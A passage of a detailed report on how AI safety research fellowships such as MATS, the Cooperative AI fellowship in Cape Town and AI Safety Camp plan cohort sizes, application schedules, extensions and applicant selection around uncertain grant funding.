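| Admit 60 and keep a waitlist | 72 | 60 | 66 |
| Admit 80 at once | 80 | 80, with money for 60 | 80, with money for 70 |
| Admit 60 and make 20 conditional offers | 75 | 60 | 67.5 |

Admitting 80 fellows looks best if the funder says yes, but a refusal would leave the program $800,000 short. An organizer with a reserve that large can cover the gap and run a smaller cohort next time. Over two cohorts, the program then funds about as many fellows as it would with a waitlist, provided it can carry over unspent money. If the grant covers only this cohort, admitting 80 funds more fellows, because the eight places left empty under the waitlist approach can't be filled later.

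Without a reserve, admitting 80 gains eight fellows half the time and forces the organizer to withdraw 20 offers the other half. That is worthwhile only if withdrawing an offer does less than 40% as much harm as a filled place does good. The harm is probably greater than that, since some of those people will have left jobs or turned down other offers, and the program will need applicants to trust it next year. If the chance of the grant were 90%, admitting 80 would be worthwhile unless a withdrawn offer did more than 3.6 times as much harm as a filled place does good. What the funder says privately about the likelihood of the grant can therefore reverse the decision.

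Conditional offers do slightly better than a waitlist in this example because candidates know that their place depends on the grant. Someone on an ordinary waitlist can't tell whether their place depends on a grant, on another applicant declining, or on a mentor changing their mind. But if the grant falls through, up to 20 people will have kept several months free for a fellowship they can't join. As with a waitlist, the candidates with the best alternatives are the most likely to leave. If the grant has an even chance of coming through and the program has no reserve, conditional offers still seem the best choice, as long as the program tells candidates when the decision will be made and what happens if the grant is refused.

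A real waitlist is less flexible than the one in the example. For Summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 126 offers and 63 people on the waitlist, or one in reserve for every two offers. But streams rank their own applicants, so someone waiting for an interpretability mentor may not suit a governance mentor. The organizer needs to decide in advance which mentors would get places 61 to 80 and ask them to keep the time free. Mentors can also withdraw, and three streams dropped out before or during that cohort, according to MATS (2026).

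MATS was in a similar position before Winter 2023–24, and that cohort reached the size it had hoped for, so planning for the larger number would have worked. One case is weak evidence of how often such a plan would succeed, and it is unclear how much of the money arrived before MATS made its offers.

### Whether money or mentor time is the limit

In its Winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS wrote that it was "bottlenecked on scholar funding and mentor time", then quoted its own earlier statement that mentor time was the limiting constraint. A simple way to tell which one limited the number of fellows is to ask whether more money would have produced more of them.

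More money would clearly have increased the number of places that winter, because most mentors had asked for more fellows than they got, and the small donors' money did add places. Nearly all mentors would have given up some of their own research to take another fellow, but only 20% said that one more would have reduced the time they spent on the fellows they already had.

By the following summer the constraint had changed, at least in governance. Replying to comments on the retrospective by utilistrutil and colleagues, Kidd wrote that MATS was not short of money for its Summer 2024 plans and that available mentors were "clearly a limiting constraint" on more governance research. MATS had approached 25 governance researchers for the next two cohorts. Seven expressed interest, and four were due to mentor that summer.

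It is harder to tell whether money or mentors limited the winter 2024–25 cohort. Mentor applicants wanted nearly three times as many fellows as MATS had places, but the cohort still finished three short of its target, and more money at that point would not have filled those places. With earlier funding, MATS could have accepted more of the 49 mentor applicants it turned down, though its advisors had rated most of them lower. How scarce mentors are therefore depends on the standard an organizer sets for them.

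A program also can't grow indefinitely by assigning more fellows to its best mentors. In its late 2025 interviews, MATS heard that supervision gets worse once a senior researcher has more than a few juniors, even when there is money to pay them.

A rough calculation suggests that the mentor time and the cash needed for an extra fellow are closer in value than a budget shows. In Winter 2023–24, fellows reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, or 30 hours over the program. Mentors who said research managers had saved them time valued that help at an average of $690 per hour saved. At that rate, 30 hours is worth about $20,700, nearly as much as the $22,400 that MATS spent on an extra fellow. At the median of two hours a week, the mentor's time is worth $13,800. Both estimates are probably too high, because some of those hours were group meetings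 and research managers did more for mentors than save time. Even so, an organizer who counts only cash leaves out much of the cost of a place.

Money can also make up for some of the shortage of mentor time. MATS expected that, once it could afford more places, research managers would enable mentors to take on more fellows. If a program can afford more fellows but its best mentors have no time left, hiring another research manager may do more good than funding a few extra places with lower-rated mentors.

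## Fitting application dates to grant decisions

Organizers need to know how many places the budget covers before they send the first offers. Those offers are hard to delay because fellows need time to leave jobs and arrange travel. Funders, however, don't schedule their decisions around any one fellowship.

### Counting back from the start date

MATS took applications for its Summer 2026 cohort from December 16 to January 18. It needed late January through March for reference checks, tests and interviews, and planned to send offers between mid-March and early April. The program was scheduled to start in June, so the earliest applicants applied more than five months ahead.

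For Autumn 2026, MATS fitted the same steps into less time. It took applications from May 12 to June 7 and planned to send offers between late July and early August, for a start on September 28. Applications were open for 26 days, compared with 33 for the summer cohort, and the program started 20 weeks after they opened, compared with about 24. Running three cohorts a year leaves less time for each, which is a likelier reason for the shorter schedule than a late grant. A late grant could have the same effect, but MATS has not cited one.

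The cycles also overlap. *MATS Residency Winter 2027* (Waudo, 2026) listed the winter program as open to applicants on August 28, a month before the autumn fellows arrived. Between September and mid-November, MATS therefore had to start paying for the summer fellows' extensions, open the autumn program and promise winter places. A program that funded each of these with a separate grant would need all three grants within eleven weeks.

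For a June cohort, a grant decision is late if it comes after mid-March, when the first offers go out. An organizer who wants to announce the number of places when applications open needs the decision by mid-December. The money can come later, since most stipends, meal costs and compute bills fall due after fellows arrive, though landlords presumably want deposits sooner.

### When funders decide

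Coefficient Giving assesses applications to fund fellowships and similar programs on a rolling basis, according to *New Coefficient Giving Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* from CSDE, a research center at the University of Washington. Organizers can apply at any time, but they have no common decision date to plan around, so they have to ask when to expect an answer. That date matters more than any published deadline because Coefficient Giving provides most of the money.

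The Survival and Flourishing Fund set an April 22 deadline for the main part of its annual round in 2026 and expected to announce recommendations in September. It tells applicants that charities typically receive their money within about 20 business days of approval (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). But some of the money passes through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that donors give from, and their checks can add one to three months.

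Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka started in 2026, is meant to be faster. It gives donors a shared pool of applications and evaluations, and splits each project's cost among the donors who want to fund it. The launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, set a deadline of August 22 for the first round and promised recommendations by October 22, with further rounds about every three months. Habryka expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round. They can withdraw until they lock in their final amounts, and then have two months to pay.

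Here are the planned dates for MATS's 2026 cycles beside those of the two funders that publish deadlines.

| Date | MATS | Funders |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 16 – Jan 18 | Summer applications | |
| Mid-March – early April | Summer offers | |
| April 22 | | Survival and Flourishing Fund deadline |
| May 12 – June 7 | Autumn applications | |
| June | Summer cohort starts | |
| Late July – early August | Autumn offers | |
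| August 22 | | Lightcone Commons deadline |
| September 6 | Winter applications close | |
| September | | Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendations |
| September 28 | Autumn cohort starts | |
| October 22 | | Lightcone Commons recommendations |
| First half of November | Winter offers | |
| About December 22 | | Last payments from Lightcone Commons donors |
| January 19, 2027 | Winter cohort starts | |

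A grant recommendation in September comes too late for the autumn cohort, whose offers went out weeks earlier. It comes after applications close for the winter cohort but before offers go out. It suits the following summer cohort best because, if MATS keeps the same calendar, it comes about three months before applications open. An organizer who applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in April 2026 could therefore rely on the money for fellows arriving in June 2027, 14 months later.

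Lightcone Commons has a much shorter wait but leaves little time to spare for a winter cohort. Its recommendations were due about ten days before the earliest November offers, so with a two-week delay, the organizer would have made those offers without an answer. Donors who took the full two months to pay would have paid only four weeks before fellows arrived.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons also have quicker routes. Most applicants for the Fund's speculation grants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and most of those approved are paid within another month. On Lightcone Commons, donors can give people they trust a budget for immediate grants. If a project that received one wins money in the next round, the first part of that money repays the budget. An organizer could use such a grant to cover the weeks before a main decision, but should not count it twice.

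Donors can also delay one another. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier funding program, described "donor-chicken", in which donors wait to see whether someone else will fund an organization first. It warned that each grant application could bring weeks to months of uncertainty. Splitting costs automatically, as Lightcone Commons does, should give donors less reason to wait, because the first to commit doesn't have to pay for everything. But it can't help an organizer whose main funder decides outside the round.

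### What a late decision does to offers

If a grant decision hasn't arrived by the date applications are due to open, an organizer can open them anyway, as MATS did for Summer 2024, or wait. Waiting means either shortening the application window or making offers later. There is no public record of MATS doing either because of a late grant, so any estimate of how many applicants a program would lose by waiting is a guess.

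Still, an organizer who opened applications in November for a January start would probably lose some candidates, because many would already have accepted places elsewhere. In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a guide for people trying to enter the field, Larkin (2026) noted that many programs had closed their winter applications by October. At least one fellow in MATS's Winter 2023–24 cohort would otherwise have joined Constellation's Astra Fellowship.

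Other candidates would keep their jobs or stay at university. When MATS asked that cohort what they would most likely have done without the program, 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside AI safety, and 13% would have taken classes. Almost half were students. MATS has said that about half its fellows are international. Autumn fellows had about eight weeks' notice, so a month's delay would have left about four weeks for people who might need to resign, get leave from a university or apply for a visa. For the autumn program, MATS would consider remote participation in exceptional cases, which helps people who need a visa but not those who need to leave a job.

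The effects of a funding shortage before the main program starts are better documented. In Nanda's online training for Winter 2023–24, MATS paid 24 participants, while 15 others took part without a stipend because of funding constraints. Since Nanda chose his final group mainly on their work in that training, a shortage at this stage favors candidates who can afford to go unpaid.

### Recruiting for Cape Town before the money arrived

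The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026, is a documented case of applications coming well before funding. Its fellows studied topics such as how groups of AI agents can interact safely and how AI can help people cooperate. AI Safety South Africa, a nonprofit, ran the fellowship with funding and research oversight from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

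More than 1,000 people had applied when AI Safety South Africa asked donors on Manifund to pay for more fellows. It had funding for six and room for another nine, at about $20,500 each. Its ideal cohort size was 12 to 15. The organizers called the small cohort their most urgent risk because six fellows were too few to form the network that people join a fellowship for. The application deadline was October 1, 2025, three months before the program began.

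Even the six places were not fully secure. The program had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, together enough for just over six places at the quoted cost. But the pledge depended on the organizers raising another $35,000. They expected the foundation to waive that condition but were still discussing it. Without the pledge, the $30,000 would have covered one place.

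The quoted cost is an average per fellow, so a seventh fellow would probably have cost less. Stipends, accommodation, travel, meals and compute made up 67% of it, or about $13,700. Research managers' salaries, the retreat and office space accounted for much of the rest, and those costs rise more slowly as a cohort grows. The budget also included a 6% buffer, about $7,400 for six fellows, which would not have covered a single place if a donor had pulled out.

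Ten fellows took part, about one in every hundred applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The listed funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the appeal had not mentioned, and the company Lambda provided computing. The organizers therefore found money for four more fellows than they could afford during the appeal, but the cohort was still at least two short of the size they wanted. The foundation gave no reason for stopping at ten. A lack of applicants is very unlikely to be the reason, but mentors' time may have been a limit as well as money.

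With 1,000 applicants, six places would mean an acceptance rate of 0.6%, and 15 places would mean 1.5%. Donors could add one fellow at a time because places were priced individually, and a "wildcard" track let them support fellows working on other topics. This probably made the appeal more attractive, but it also meant the organizers couldn't be sure of the final number of fellows until all the donors had decided.

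### The extension as a second deadline

Fellows who want to continue after the main program need another funding decision, often within weeks. In 2024, MATS's main program ended on March 15 and the extension began on April 1. MATS reported that 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for support during the extension, and the fund accepted 30 (71%). Five other fellows already had grants they could use.

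Fellows had to prepare these applications while still doing their main research. MATS designed the research plan, due halfway through the program, around the fund's application, and one of the fund's grantmakers held a workshop on how it made decisions and how much money it had. A fellow who applied at the halfway point, about February 10, needed an answer within seven weeks to start the extension on time. When MATS wrote its retrospective, some of the 50 extension applicants had apparently begun, while two were still waiting for a decision. MATS didn't explain why those two were waiting, but a pending grant is one possible reason.

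Besides outside funding, MATS considered mentors' endorsements and research plan grades, and it accepted 36 of the 50. It valued outside grants partly because they meant that someone else had evaluated the research. This is reasonable, but the grant was not really an independent check, because many fellows reused parts of their research plans in their applications to the fund. A well-written plan could therefore help them twice. A funder with limited money may also reject good research. In total, 35 fellows had a grant from the fund or an earlier one, almost as many as the 36 whom MATS accepted. They were not necessarily the same people, since some fellows may have had money from Open Philanthropy, but funding may have nearly determined who could continue.

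At the start of the program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, but by the end 82% felt confident. Yet they also saw funding as a bigger obstacle to their careers than they had at the start. MATS thought this might be because fewer mentors had hired their fellows straight after the program. It also pointed out that fellows had just received a grant when they answered the first survey, so they would have been less worried about money then.

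A break at this point can hurt projects because ten weeks is rarely enough to finish one. MATS wrote in its account of the 2024 extension that almost all fellows felt they were just building momentum when the main program ended, and were far from publishable results. About three-quarters went on to publish a paper, a post or code, though MATS based its findings on surveys of only 16 and 18 people.

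The 17 days between the main program and the extension also left fellows little time to move. London was the usual base, partly because visitors could do independent research there for up to six months, while the US typically limited visits to three. Nearly half of the extension fellows worked remotely, mainly for visa and personal reasons. Each fellow who used the London office received a separate invoice, which created extra work for everyone involved.

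Now that the extension is fully funded, MATS no longer lists outside funding as a criterion, and relies on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of work from the main program. About 75% of fellows now continue, up from 57% (36 of 63) in spring 2024. Guaranteed funding probably explains some of the increase, but MATS has also changed how it reviews applicants and how long the extension lasts.

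Fellows no longer have to find their own grants, so MATS has to be sure it has the money. Each six-month extension for the autumn cohort would cost MATS up to about $94,000, including the stipend and $8,000 a month for compute. About 90 fellows would continue from a cohort of 120, so their extensions would cost up to about $8.5 million in total, compared with $4.9 million for all 120 places in the main program at Kidd's marginal cost.

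The commitment is also long. MATS was advertising the summer extension by January 2026, and a fellow who continued for a full year after August would still be receiving money in August 2027. A one-year grant that began when applications opened would have run out eight months earlier. For the autumn cohort, MATS offers six months by default and has fellows apply again for another six, so it doesn't have to commit the full year's funding at once.

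### The closing of the Long-Term Future Fund

Even if MATS brought back the 2024 arrangement, fellows could not rely on it, because the fund that supported most of them has closed. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* says the fund no longer takes applications or donations.

The fund still had money. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives one manager's personal reasons for leaving. Few other funders made AI safety grants when the fund started in 2017, but several now make many. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. And many of the grants this manager found most exciting were legally complicated for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, which is how fellows would usually have received money for an extension.

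The managers had about $3.7 million left. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million for a successor. Applicants who had agreed to let the fund share their applications did not need to submit a new one to Lightcone Commons.

EA Funds launched that successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a new full-time team. The fund accepts applications at any time, including from individuals. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists training for researchers among the work it supports. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, a range that includes the $46,000 stipend for a six-month MATS extension.

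But the new fund started with only about $1 million, enough for about 21 such extensions if it paid for nothing else. Its predecessor supported 30 MATS fellows in one spring. EA Funds hopes to raise much more and expects a large increase in donations from people who have made money from AI. It has not yet promised a response time, and it warned that decisions would be slower in the first few months.

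Donors also have less guidance for now. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, had assessed the Long-Term Future Fund. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that it couldn't apply that assessment to a fund with a different team and scope, and also reports that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

The other options are slower or harder for individuals to use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend money for an independent researcher unless an organization, called a fiscal sponsor, receives the grant on the researcher's behalf. Lightcone Commons accepts individuals, but if its second round comes three months after the first, it will announce recommendations around January 22, 2027. Someone whose fellowship ended on December 4 would wait seven weeks for an answer and perhaps another two months for the money. A program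 that can't fund a full extension could help by paying fellows a stipend for two or three months while they wait, and by having them apply for grants in the first weeks of the program instead of halfway through.

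## Selecting fellows when applicants far outnumber places

An acceptance rate is the number of places divided by the number of applications, so it can't show by itself whether a program has lost funding. A hypothetical program with 120 places and 2,200 applications accepts 5.5% of them. The rate falls to 4.5% if a funding cut reduces the program to 100 places, but also if it keeps all 120 places and receives another 440 applications.

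### How MATS's acceptance rate fell

In Winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or 15%. For Summer 2026, it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis published online. The rate fell because applications grew fivefold while places only doubled, so the fall is not evidence of a funding cut. Had applications stayed at 429, the 126 places would have raised the rate to 29%.

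The table adds the cohorts in between and Summer 2022, the first cohort with open applications. Most of the application counts come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, which covers completed applications. The rates for Summer 2022 and Summer 2025 come from someone writing for MATS in the online discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

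| Cohort | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 filled | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | 3–5% (expected) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 filled | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | About 100 filled | 4.3% or 7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offered | 5.7% |

The Summer 2024 rate is a forecast that MATS gave donors while it was still raising money. At that rate, it expected to admit between 37 and 61 of its 1,220 applicants. MATS later told donors that it needed no more money for that cohort, so the final rate may have been higher. The following winter's rate was higher partly because about 300 fewer people applied.

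Summer 2025 has two rates. The lower one is based on everyone who entered the first stage, and the higher one is based only on those who completed every stage. With about 100 fellows, these rates imply roughly 2,300 and 1,400 applicants, and the second number is close to the 1,454 completed applications in the table.

This makes it hard to tell whether the rate rose or fell between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026. Applicants for the later cohort began with a general form and applied to individual streams only if they advanced, so the 2,203 applications look more like a first-stage count. On that basis the rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7%, although comparing 5.7% with 7% would suggest a fall.

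The effort of applying can also affect the acceptance rate. For Summer 2026, MATS (2026) shortened the first form, and most people finished it in one or two hours. That may have attracted applicants who would have skipped a longer one. For Winter 2027, MATS told applicants to set aside a few hours, including 20 minutes for a reasoning test. If fewer people applied as a result, the acceptance rate will rise even if the number of places stays the same.

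Two other fellowships have published enough data to calculate a 2026 acceptance rate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, or 5.8%. Applications rose 35% from the year before, so if the number of fellows was the same in 2025, that year's rate was almost 8%. The foundation's Cape Town fellowship accepted about 1%. The PhD fellowship pays for research budgets and events, and only some of its fellows receive money for living expenses, so its places don't cost the same as those in Cape Town. The PhD fellowship's acceptance rate is similar to MATS's, but this is probably a coincidence.

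SPAR, a research program that people can join remotely and part-time, had about 300 participants in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. The commenter writing for MATS pointed out that a program can grow more easily if it is remote and doesn't pay stipends. Such a program would presumably also lose fewer places if its grant shrank, so its acceptance rate would depend mainly on its numbers of applicants and mentors.

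### When mentors chose their own fellows

In Winter 2023–24, each mentor set their own questions and tasks. David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Jessica Rumbelow asked what someone could learn about a model's training data just by giving the model inputs and reading its outputs. Nanda asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem, with a limit of 16 hours.

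MATS set demanding application tasks because it was looking for a few exceptional fellows and needed to distinguish very good applicants from good ones. Because mentor time was scarce, it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. It accepted that the tasks would deter some promising people.

Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor, so the overall rate of 15% was a poor guide to an individual applicant's chances. At 2.6%, a mentor accepts about one applicant in 38, so the second-best of the 38 is rejected, while someone weaker might get into a less popular stream. Funding also affects these rates unevenly. If a popular mentor has one place and the budget allows a second, the chance of acceptance doubles for that mentor's applicants and stays the same for everyone else.

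One applicant could also take up several mentors' time. In Summer 2024, some mentors set tasks of about ten hours, according to MATS's *Program Overview*, and applicants could choose from 40 mentors. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* recounts how its writer interviewed with twelve of them, received five offers and then went elsewhere. The writer later learned that these numbers were unusually high.

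Mentors also had complaints. After Winter 2023–24, one asked for better coordination between streams. Another, who was friends with an applicant, scored everyone in a spreadsheet to be fair to the rest. The scoring took a lot of time and, in the mentor's view, made little difference.

In Summer 2025, mentors still reviewed applications independently, and MATS told applicants that their answers to mentors' questions and their research experience would count most. MATS added a partial central review for Winter 2026, and Summer 2026 was the first cohort for which it reviewed applications centrally before mentors saw them.

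### A shortage of coding tests

In Winter 2023–24, MATS tried to spare mentors some of this reading by hiring CodeSignal, a company that runs programming tests, to screen applicants for streams that do experiments on AI models. Ethan Perez, a MATS mentor, had suggested it. MATS had tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read the applications first to choose who would take one. Ideally, everyone applying to those streams would have taken the test before a mentor looked at their application.

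Having mentors choose applicants before testing them, instead of after, weakened the screening and took up more of their time. Testing everyone can reveal strong programmers whose written applications look ordinary. Mentors can miss these programmers if they test only the applicants they already like.

Of the fellows MATS accepted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. Some applicants with perfect scores didn't get in. Two mentors accounted for a disproportionate share of the fellows with lower scores, and one of them had rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect score. In a later survey, that mentor said they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

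The mentor may still have chosen well, because a programming test measures only part of what a researcher needs, and scores may not predict how fellows perform. But an organizer who cuts back on tests to save money should weigh the savings against the hours mentors then spend reading applications. For its next program, MATS secured enough tests to screen everyone applying to mentors who needed fellows with engineering experience.

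### The Summer 2026 pipeline

The analysis of the 2026 applications is dated May 10, before the cohort began, and has no named author. Its recommendations for the autumn cohort read like advice from someone inside MATS. An AI may have done much of the work, since the technical notes refer to CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Anthropic's coding agent.

MATS's own website supports the general outline, giving a similar cohort size and describing a general application followed by interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples, depending on the stream. It doesn't give the number of people at each stage, so the figures below come only from the unsigned analysis.

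| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached stream applications | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Drew interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

In the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more research tracks. A language model rejected the roughly one in ten applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It also suggested which streams might suit each applicant.

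In the second stage, language models graded the remaining applications against written criteria. This removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage. MATS could grade almost 2,000 applications this way, whereas in Winter 2023–24 it couldn't afford to give most applicants a coding test.

In the third stage, those who got through applied to individual streams. Streams invited some to an interview or a work test, or sent them a take-home task, then ranked the people they wanted. Everyone on a stream's ranking got an offer or a place on the waitlist.

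Multiplying the percentages in the last column gives the overall acceptance rate of 5.7%. Only the final step depends directly on the number of places. An organizer waiting for a grant decision could therefore run every earlier stage on schedule and set the number of offers at the end. The program would risk asking hundreds of people to do interviews and work tests for places it then can't fund.

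Offer rates also differed between tracks. The empirical track, for research based on experiments, had 1,683 applicants and 107 offers, a rate of 6.4%. The rate was 5.4% in technical governance, 5.2% in theory, 3.8% in policy and strategy, and 2.2% in compute infrastructure. Applicants who chose more than one track are counted in each.

The analysis gives two counts of the people who reached the third stage, 804 in the table above and 1,059 in MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. The lower count comes from a field recording the furthest stage each person reached, while the higher one probably includes everyone who applied to at least one stream. For the empirical track, the two counts are 638 and 791. The difference of 153 is close to the number of people MATS let through by special routes, so the lower count may leave them out. Streams ranked 24% of the people who reached them by the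 lower count, or 18% by the higher.

### Scoring an applicant for empirical research

MATS gave each empirical applicant a composite score, which runs from 0 to 4. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

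Relevance is a multiplier for how well the applicant's research experience fits the streams they want to join. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for experience in a neighboring area and 0.60 for distant experience. It's unclear how MATS judged this before people applied to streams, though the first form let them name streams that interested them.

A hypothetical applicant scores 3 for research skills, 3 for machine learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Their technical execution score is 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.9. With directly relevant experience, their composite score is 1.5 + 1.015 + 0.45, or about 2.97. With distant experience, the first term falls to 0.9 and the composite to about 2.37.

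The average for empirical applicants in the third stage was 2.46, so the multiplier alone moves this person from well above average to slightly below it. Even perfect technical and soft skills wouldn't make up the difference, because an applicant with the same research score and distant experience would still get only 2.90. This puts people changing fields at a serious disadvantage, which may be reasonable for a twelve-week project but matters for a program that aims to bring new people into the field.

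MATS chose the weights by judgment. The analysis tests them by comparing the composite scores of third-stage applicants whom streams ranked with the scores of those they didn't. In a random pair with one applicant from each group, the ranked applicant has the higher score about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weighting all five components equally does just as well. Weights fitted to the streams' actual choices reach 71%, but with only 65 ranked applicants in the sample, the improvement could be due to chance. The exact weights seem to matter much less than using a score at all.

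Central scoring also uses one score for streams that require different strengths. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, interpretability streams favored mathematics and relevant research experience, while streams working on control and oversight favored software engineering and soft skills. Mentors who reviewed all their own applicants could apply their own standards from the start, but central scoring can eliminate someone very well suited to one stream before its mentors see the application.

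### Who would a stricter cutoff exclude?

MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends a stricter cutoff for later cohorts, automatically rejecting the bottom 30–40% of third-stage empirical applicants by score because almost none of them have a real chance. The analysis's own data contradict this, since 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in that sample came from the bottom 40%. A 40% cutoff might have saved mentors time, but it would have excluded a quarter of the applicants whom streams wanted.

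MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* has a similar problem. Its commentary suggests that applicants in the bottom three-fifths of the empirical pool almost never reached the third stage, but its figures show that about 260 of them did, a third of everyone at that stage. The commentary is less reliable than the tables, so organizers should check the numbers before adopting its recommendations.

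Some applicants with low scores advanced because MATS had deliberately provided other routes. It advanced 14 applicants for scoring in the top 10% on the coding test, and another 133 because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares how they did.

Streams ranked five of the 14 people (36%) who advanced on their coding scores, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. This is encouraging, but the group is too small to rule out luck. The analysis also compares this group with the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally, none of whom any stream ranked, which makes the result look stronger. But those low scorers had an average composite score of 0.06, while rejected applicants averaged 1.78. Someone had probably entered their missing scores as zero, so the comparison is uninformative.

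The language model's recommendations did less well. Streams ranked 13 of the 118 people it recommended (11%), excluding those it recommended only for Nanda's stream. That is below the average for the stage, but those 13 people would otherwise have been eliminated.

Nanda ran his own selection alongside the central one. Of his 23 trainees in the pipeline, nine passed the second stage of the central review, and streams ranked five of them. Streams also ranked eight of the 14 who failed. Passing therefore made essentially no difference to their chances of being ranked, probably because Nanda or another mentor had better evidence than a written application. The sample is small, but it supports letting mentors bring in people whose work they already know.

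None of this shows how many good applicants the score wrongly rejected. In the analysis, no stream ranked any of the 892 empirical applicants who failed the second stage and had no special route. But streams reviewed hardly any of them, so they would probably have gone unranked even if they were strong. An organizer could check by sending mentors a small random sample of rejected applicants without their scores. Fifty would be enough to show whether the cutoff was rejecting many good applicants, though mentors would have some extra reading.

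### Matching fellows to streams

By the time of the analysis, 108 people had accepted an offer for Summer 2026. Of these, 40 (37%) got their first-choice stream, 21 their second and five their third, so 61% got one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked lower. The remaining 18 joined a stream they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking.

Among the 90 people who accepted an offer from a stream on their list, 44% got their first choice, which is good given how few offers there were. The share would be lower among everyone with an offer if those who declined or hadn't yet answered mostly had offers from streams they liked less. At worst, 40 of 126 offers, or 32%, were for a first choice.

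Applicants also changed their minds about streams during the process, and streams ranked some people who hadn't chosen them on the first form. The analysis recommends making the choice of stream optional on that form, which would also help a program that is still confirming mentors when applications open.

For Winter 2027, MATS lets people apply to any number of streams within the tracks where they advance. It then combines the streams' rankings with the applicants' own and sends each successful applicant a single offer. Nobody can collect five offers, as one Summer 2024 applicant did, so mentors don't have to wait while someone chooses between MATS streams. Applicants can still turn MATS down for another program, and the mentor then has to use the waitlist.

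## Running a cohort with little or no funding

AI Safety Camp has run eleven cohorts, which it calls editions, since 2018, despite many kinds of funding problems. In this online program, small teams work part-time for about three months on a project meant to make AI safer or slow its development. Remmelt Ellen helped organize all but one of the first ten editions. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, helped organize four, including editions 8 to 10.

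### Two volunteers and 159 participants

The camp was short of money long before its worst year for funding. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen told donors that the organizers got by on little in some years and suddenly received a large grant in others. He thought editions 3 and 4, both run very cheaply, were the worst. But he was burned out during edition 3, and the pandemic forced edition 4 online, so lack of money was probably not the only reason.

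Some of the camp's later grants came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Charities that had received FTX money then faced clawbacks, or demands to return the money so that it could go to FTX's creditors. AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 to cover possible claims. Early in 2023 the organizers asked Open Philanthropy to replace the money, and it declined.

In June 2023, the organizers of AI Safety Camp froze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator had to leave. The write-up of edition 8, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023), included an appeal on behalf of the organizers who had lost their pay. Ellen and Linsefors then decided to run one more edition as volunteers.

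That was edition 9, which ran from January to April 2024. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it was earmarked for stipends, so the organizers could pay participants and not themselves.

About 130 people joined 26 projects. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports 159 participants in total, the most of any edition so far, with the fewest staff. The figure of 130 probably excludes project leads.

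While edition 9 was running, the organizers warned that they had no savings left for another edition and would not run edition 10 without funding. They published two budgets. The $58,000 budget covered pay for two people for four months, but no stipends, continuing support for teams or time to evaluate the program. The normal budget, $313,000, covered pay for three people for six months and $185,000 in stipends.

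A private donor gave €5,000, and five others pledged $7,000 through Manifund, which would return the pledges unless they reached $28,000. By the end of April, the organizers had just enough to pay themselves for one more edition. Ellen later wrote that they had also found money for back pay, so the volunteers were apparently paid for edition 9. She didn't say where the money came from.

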